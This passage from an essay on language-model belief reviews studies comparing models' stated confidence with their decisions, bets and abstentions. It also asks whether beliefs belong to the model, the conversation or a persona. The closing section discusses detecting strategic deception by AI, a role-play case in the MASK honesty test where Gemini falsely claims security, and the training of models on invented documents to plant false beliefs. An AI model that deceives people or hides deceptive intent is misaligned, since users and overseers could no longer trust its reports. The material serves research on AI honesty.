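Here t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the agent learns about the button. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule requires pressing every button once before repeating any.

The model wrote out the rule, calculated the scores and then chose. In 87% of its responses, its calculations identified the right button. Yet among those responses, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the one with the highest score among those it had already tried. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the 87% at 89% and the 58% at 64%.)

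In one printed response, the model gives the untried buttons infinite scores and adds "We'll explore these later". It then writes that green has the highest score, about 1.47, and presses green. The press matches this last statement, but the statement conflicts with the infinite scores the model wrote earlier. Because the conflict is between two statements, the example doesn't fit a simple division between a system that speaks and a system that acts.

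The model first wrote that an untried button had the highest score and then that green did. It may have lost track of its own calculation, or written the second statement to justify a preference for a button that had already given high rewards, so the two statements don't show that it believed both. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button first, it did almost as well as the rule. So it could choose sensibly among familiar buttons, and its main difficulty was trying new ones.

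### Stated confidence, bets and abstentions

Bets are another way to compare a model's answers with its actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models about 366 open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They estimated each model's confidence both from the probability it stated and from the probabilities it assigned to the answers "true" and "false". They then showed each model a market price and asked it to bet some of $100.

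If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 45%, it should bet that the event will happen. No model bet in the direction its confidence implied more than 79% of the time in any version of the test. Some strong models, including those in the GPT series, bet the wrong way more than half the time. Most of the models understood the task, since six of the seven always chose the right side when betting on a fair coin at unfair prices.

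These bets look like better evidence of contradictory beliefs than a collision with a wall does, because each bet seems to imply a probability. Seeing the market price doesn't easily explain the wrong bets. If a model moved its estimate from 60% towards a market price of 45%, it would still have a reason to bet on the event as long as its estimate stayed above 45%.

However, the betting prompt told each model to form its own estimate before betting, and that estimate might have differed from the earlier one. The prompt's wording may also have influenced the bets. The example prompt printed in the paper shows only a bet on "yes", while the coin-toss prompt shows one bet on each side. If models tended to copy the example, they would bet similarly in different versions of the test, whatever they had said about the event. Pal and colleagues also acknowledge that poor methods of measuring confidence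 may cause some of the inconsistency.

In another test, confidence did help predict the models' behaviour. When the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong, most were more likely to defend answers they had been more confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means greater confidence always went with more frequent defence, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. A model's confidence can therefore be related to one kind of behaviour but have little connection with another.

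Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models would decline to answer when a mistake was costly. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt. If p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty, answering is worthwhile only when:

p − (1 − p) × L ≥ 0, so p ≥ L / (1 + L)

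With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The researchers tried penalties of up to 100 on a set of very difficult questions. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but it almost never declined to answer. Its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's matched it 40% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

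The stated confidence still contained useful information. When the researchers applied the rule to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, its average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The model might have had a belief about its accuracy but not used it when deciding whether to answer. Alternatively, training may have given it a tendency to answer that overrides that belief. The penalty also has no effect on the model outside the prompt, much as the smokers lost nothing by disregarding missed gains in the investment game. Without evidence that the model wants to avoid losing points, its decision to answer doesn't show how likely it believes it is to be right.

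Wang and colleagues warn that the confidence a model states may not be its real estimate, and that its decision to answer might fit a different, internal one. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* sets out conditions under which a model's reported probabilities can't be the beliefs behind its actions. If a model met those conditions, we would still have to decide whether its reports expressed other beliefs or none.

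### Results from other and stronger models

The available evidence suggests that the gap doesn't disappear completely in models more capable than gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 2, which are fairly weak. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) tested frontier models on a simulated task and compared how well they detected the causes of trouble with how well they responded. Their detection rates were within four percentage points of one another, but their overall skill varied widely, and most of their failures were in control rather than in estimating the state. The study used only one task and ran each model once for each starting condition.

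*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the gap between knowing and doing was the largest source of error for every strong system it tested, including one that reasons before acting. Some systems failed to combine facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next step towards their goal. One model read the situation almost perfectly, but its performance still improved by 16 points when it was given the next sub-goal, such as "find the key first", which specifies what to do with facts it already has. No amount of extra facts produced that improvement.

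Differences between the questions can make this gap look larger than it is. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) had models play card games and other games with hidden information, and compared their actions with the best response to their stated beliefs. Where the models' actions responded to the situation at all, Qwen's matched the best response 19 percentage points more often than chance and Mistral's 17 points more often, while OLMo's matched it slightly less often than chance. But the question about beliefs specified an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, while the question about actions described no opponent. A model could therefore have had good reason to act differently from its stated belief.

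*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also gives evidence that belief is useful for predicting what highly capable models do, at least in the settings it examined.

### Contradiction, unused information or failed execution

The agent that walked into walls had contradictory beliefs only if it represented the blocked cell as open and that representation guided its move. Its correct answer in another run isn't evidence of this. The collision isn't either, because an agent that never considered the wall could make the same move.

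In Elga and Rayo's terms, the agent's access table would list the cell as blocked in the row for answering questions, but might list nothing about it in the row for choosing a move. So the best explanation for now is that the agent has the information but doesn't use it when choosing a move. A representationalist would ask whether the model could have used the information in planning, or only in answering a direct question. An interpretationist could say that the agent knows where the walls are if attributing this knowledge to it predicts nearly all of its moves, and treat the collisions as lapses.

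Some results suggest that putting information into words can help a model use it. Pal and colleagues asked three smaller models to state their confidence along with each answer, then challenged the answers. Using a measure of confidence based on repeated answers, they found that the models became more consistent in defending the answers they were surer of. Llama's score rose from 0.59 to 0.77 and Gemma's from 0.58 to 0.83. But putting a belief into words isn't always enough. The models in Wang and colleagues' study often stated their confidence and still answered when they should have declined.

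A researcher could distinguish the explanations for the wall cases by having the agent write down, in the same run and just before it moves, whether each neighbouring cell is blocked. If it then stopped walking into walls, it had probably been failing to use information it could already access. If it wrote "the cell on the right is blocked" and went right anyway, with no sign that it was trying to stay put, the failure would be in execution. If it wrote that the cell was open whenever it was planning a route, but blocked whenever someone simply asked, the case for contradictory beliefs would be much stronger.

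## Language models asked one question in sixteen forms

The agent's collisions with walls came from a handful of decisions by a single model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a preprint from September 2026, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder put the same questions to nine models in many forms. They wanted to know whether one number for a model's degree of belief could predict all of its answers to a question. If a model's estimates came from one system and its decisions from another, one number should predict both poorly.

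### Sixteen requests about one patient

The study covers three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

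Smolin and Wilder made 16 separate requests about each case. Three ask how likely something is: as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision. One simply asks whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 cover four levels of risk in three versions each. Here are the three versions for one level:

- **Threshold.** Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
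- **Costs.** Failing to screen a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.
- **Bet.** Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point if not.

A model that decides only by the average result should make the same choice in all three. If the probability of disease is z, the bet is worth 2z − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive when z is above one third.

### One hidden number behind every answer

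Suppose the model has a degree of belief z that the patient has the disease. An observer can't see z, but she can estimate it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is:

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The researchers estimate α and β for each request from a separate set of cases. They require β to be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely.

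Suppose that α and β for the bet above have the invented values 2.77 and 4, and that a model's three probability answers about a patient imply a z of 0.5. Since logit(0.5) is 0, the right-hand side is 2.77, and the model has a 94% chance of accepting the bet. For a patient with a z of 0.2, logit(z) is −1.39, the right-hand side is about −2.77, and the chance is 6%. A less decisive model might have a β of 1 and an α of 0.69. It would still switch from rejecting to accepting at a z of one third, but its chances of accepting for these two patients would be 67% and 33%.

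Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and vice versa. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases in which the model had answered differently and checked how often the predictions put the two in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower.

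A flexible enough formula can fit almost anything, so the researchers also tested theirs on requests they hadn't used to fit it. They fitted the formula to two of the three versions in two of the three domains, then used it to predict decisions for the remaining version in the remaining domain. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for the others.

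The study also suggests another way to interpret models whose bets contradict their stated confidence, as many did in Pal and colleagues' forecasting test. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet that gains 2 points if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The refusal seems to conflict with the estimate, because at 60% the bet is worth 0.8 points on average. But if the model accepts such bets only when its estimate is above 65%, the 60% estimate predicts both answers. The weaker models often behaved like this, requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. They seem to have been using one estimate with the wrong threshold.

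### What a second number would have shown

Smolin and Wilder then let each model have two hidden numbers. The first still determined the probability the model reported, but its decisions could depend on both. If a model reported risks from one estimate and made decisions from another, it might report a 30% risk for two patients but recommend screening and accept nearly every bet for only one of them. The second number would capture that difference. Adding it left the accuracy of the predictions almost unchanged across all 27 combinations of model and domain.

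This is good evidence against a split between what strong models estimate and what they decide when asked. It also suggests that the weaker models' answers were noisy rather than divided, since a second number didn't help predict those either.

The test is much weaker evidence about action. Almost every prompt has the model write out its reasoning and then choose an answer, so a "decision" to screen a patient is one more statement about the patient. A smoker could give answers to 16 questions about the dangers of smoking that all reflect a single degree of belief, and still smoke. Unlike the agent in the grid, no model in the study had to carry out a plan over many steps.

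The test would also miss the kind of inconsistency found in Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. All 16 requests come with the same patient profile, which is like asking Lewis 16 questions on the train. To look for fragments, a researcher would have to change the setting, perhaps by asking about the same patient's risk during a conversation about insurance. The test could miss rare conflicts too, because a model's score would hardly change if its decisions conflicted with its own estimates for two or three of the 100 or so patients in the test set.

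A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the right threshold would fit the formula perfectly, though it clearly has no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They claim only that the idea of belief helps to predict what capable models do. An interpretationist may not need much more than that, though she would want the idea to work for more than yes-or-no questions. A representationalist would want to find the risk estimate inside the model and see what else the model uses it for.

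### Decisions that reveal more than the reports

Wilder had also worked on a related study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models how likely it was that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them for a diagnosis. They proposed two tests that the reported probability should pass if it is the belief behind the diagnosis. Neither test requires knowing the model's preferences, a requirement that weakened the earlier experiments on betting and declining to answer.

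The first test is whether the diagnosis contains information about the patient that the reported probability leaves out. Suppose a model reports a 30% risk for 100 patients and diagnoses the condition in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 turn out to have it, compared with 10 of the other 60, then the diagnoses contain information that the reported 30% doesn't. The second test is whether the model's choices shift towards treating the patient as ill when it reports a higher probability.

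Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations failed the first test, but mostly by a small amount. Using the diagnosis as well as the reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and about 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed. The results for the other six were consistent with choices that sometimes didn't shift at all.

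A model with a single belief would fail the first test if it reported that belief imprecisely, so the failures don't by themselves show that reports and decisions come from different beliefs. Suppose the model's estimate for a patient is 40%, but it reports 30% in one conversation and 50% in another. A diagnosis based on the 40% would add information to either report. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from many answers at once, which removes much of this noise. Once they took z into account, the decisions of highly capable models contained little further information about the true state of affairs. The two studies used different models and tasks, so imprecise reporting is a plausible but not established explanation of the failures.

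Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent reporting and acting at random would pass the first test, and that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass both.

The researchers also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose half the babies in a group have jaundice, and a model puts the risk of illness at 50% for those with jaundice and 20% for those without. It should put the risk for a random baby from the group at 35%. The models' errors on these checks were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical method, and models that did well on the other tests didn't necessarily do well on these. A model's reported probabilities can therefore be a useful guide to its decisions even if they break the rules of probability.

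### Model, conversation or persona

It isn't obvious what holds the beliefs these studies measure. A language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that thousands of people may use at once. Each conversation is a separate run of the model, and within a conversation the model may take on a character, or persona.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much separate runs agree. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict its answers after another, but usually less well than they predicted other answers after the same reasoning. This suggests that runs share many beliefs from training but can reach different conclusions. It doesn't show that each run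 is a separate believer, because a person who thinks about a hard question on two days may also give two different answers.

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs", which an observer can ascribe from its behaviour while leaving open whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons. The model doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations for one set of beliefs to fit. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a computer in New York may process one message and a computer in Texas the next, while each handles many other conversations.

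Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view from interpretationism. They look for the thing whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires to it. They think we can do this for a single run, but not for the model as a whole, because a run tends to be helpful, honest and harmless and also pursues any goals in its instructions.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about how many minds a conversation contains when a company switches it from one model to another. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity in Claude represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, which ended with that word. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end with "habit"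 instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would then contain two minds, one after the other, whereas Chalmers would count one.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even a conversation with one model contains no lasting believer, because too little connects one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries forward much more than the written text, including states like the plan to write "rabbit". *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also rejects the idea that the characters people talk to are illusions, and argues that they can be understood as having beliefs and desires.

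A persona can change during a conversation even when the model doesn't. Chalmers uses the name Aura for a seemingly conscious being that some people have written to him about, which emerged in their long conversations with a model. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had drifted into this persona and edited the model's stored activity from its earlier replies, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. They think a mind might therefore be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. Alternatively, it might be whatever in the model produces that persona, in which case every conversation with Aura would involve the same mind.

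Whether a language model has contradictory beliefs can depend on whether it has a separate mind in each conversation or one mind across all of them. Suppose one user convinces Aura that a bridge has reopened, and another convinces it that the bridge hasn't. If each conversation has its own mind, two believers disagree, but if Aura is one mind, it believes both claims. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this contradiction very troubling, because each belief has its own explanation, as when a person believes different things at different times.

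Aura's beliefs would resemble Lewis's two maps of Princeton, except that they would normally stay separate, because what one user tells Aura doesn't reach the other conversation unless someone copies it there. We can predict what Aura will say about the bridge in each conversation from what that user has said. Adding that a single mind believes both things doesn't improve the prediction.

### Standards for saying that a model believes something

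Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for deciding whether a state inside a language model represents a belief. The state should be mostly accurate on subjects the model has had a chance to learn about. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a claim and its denial as true. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Yamin and colleagues regard their work as a way of testing for use, but they look only at a model's output, so they can't tell which internal state it is using. The probes that Okcu and colleagues trained had the opposite limitation, because they measured internal states but couldn't show which ones the model used.

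*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by what makes them correct. A model that can name the capital of France carries the information that it is Paris, but that isn't enough for belief. Nor is representing Paris as the capital, since someone can do that while imagining or supposing. Someone who supposes that it will rain tomorrow hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't, but someone who believes it will rain has. Believing both p and not-p is also a fault, while writing one novel in which p is true and another in which it is false is not. This standard is hard to apply to language models because their early training rewards them for predicting the next word of a text, whether or not the text is true.

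A dispositionalist would start from how the model tends to behave. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives some support for ascribing beliefs on this basis, because capable models' probabilities, choices and bets are consistent with each other. But the study doesn't test for the feelings that Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism includes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act, so the case for ascribing beliefs would be weaker if a model met only one of these standards.

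Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, is more cautious. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he accepts that it is natural to speak loosely of a chatbot's beliefs, but he thinks the word "belief" belongs mainly to creatures that change their behaviour in response to what they find out by interacting with the world. A simple chatbot can't, for example, check whether a pot is full of water. He thinks less caution is needed as engineers give models cameras, web searches and ways to run programs. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he similarly says that such additions increasingly justify more literal talk of belief.

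By this standard, the questions about kidney patients are a poor test of belief, however consistent the answers are, because no model could order a blood test and change its estimate after seeing the result. The grid is a better test because the agent's moves change what it sees next, though the agent couldn't learn from walking into a wall.

### Lying without a settled belief

Someone who lies says something she believes is false, so to show that a model has lied, we have to show what it believed. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a more demanding idea, strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of this to test methods for detecting it.

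Misleading behaviour isn't enough to show that a dog is thinking about what its owner believes. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out and plays, may simply have learned that whining gets it into the garden. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner obviously doesn't believe it.

A model may also say something false because it is playing a part. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model is a secret service agent and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, although the prompt implied otherwise. It also described its rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. When they told Gemini that it could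 stop role-playing in such cases, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini.

Research on personas gives some support for distinguishing role-play from belief. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues, which found that playing historical characters left a model's internal representations of truth largely unchanged. Those representations changed more when training on narrow data, such as insecure code, had made a model behave badly across many subjects. So a false statement made in role-play might conflict with what the model represents as true, while one made after such training might agree with it.

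A common way to check whether a model is lying is to ask it the same question in a neutral setting and see whether its answers conflict. This works only if the model believes the same thing in both settings. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie. But "pretend" also implies that the story is false, which might make it easier for Gemini to drop, so Gemini could have been following its instructions in both cases.

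People's actions often help us settle what they believe. If a man tells the police that his house is empty and then carries two dinners up to the attic, we have good reason to think he was lying. A chatbot mostly just produces more text. If it says p in one conversation and not-p in another, we have no more reason to treat one statement as its real belief than the other. It is also unclear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. We can often infer what an animal believes by assuming that it wants food or safety, but for a model we would have to work out its beliefs and desires at the same time.

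Asking the question in 16 forms doesn't show whether a model is reporting what it believes. Smolin and Wilder suggest that their results support tests like MASK, which assume that models have beliefs to lie about. The results do suggest that capable models answer from a fairly stable estimate when they have no apparent reason to mislead anyone. But a model that skilfully hid a patient's risk would report a low probability, turn down the bets and recommend against screening. A single underlying probability would predict all of these answers, though it would be the one the model was pretending to believe.

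Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by giving a model a belief. They train it on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, so that they can later tell whether it is lying about that claim. Smith and colleagues report that the training sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. To check whether it has worked, researchers still need a way to tell what the model believes. The reasoning a model writes before its answer can be better evidence, because the model sometimes writes that it intends to deceive, but future models may deceive without writing this down.

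Models that can use tools give observers more actions to compare with what they say. Suppose a coding agent tells its user that a database has a backup, then makes one before a risky change. This suggests that it didn't believe its own statement, though it might only have wanted a second copy. To tell which, we would need to know whether it still makes a backup when it has just seen that one exists.
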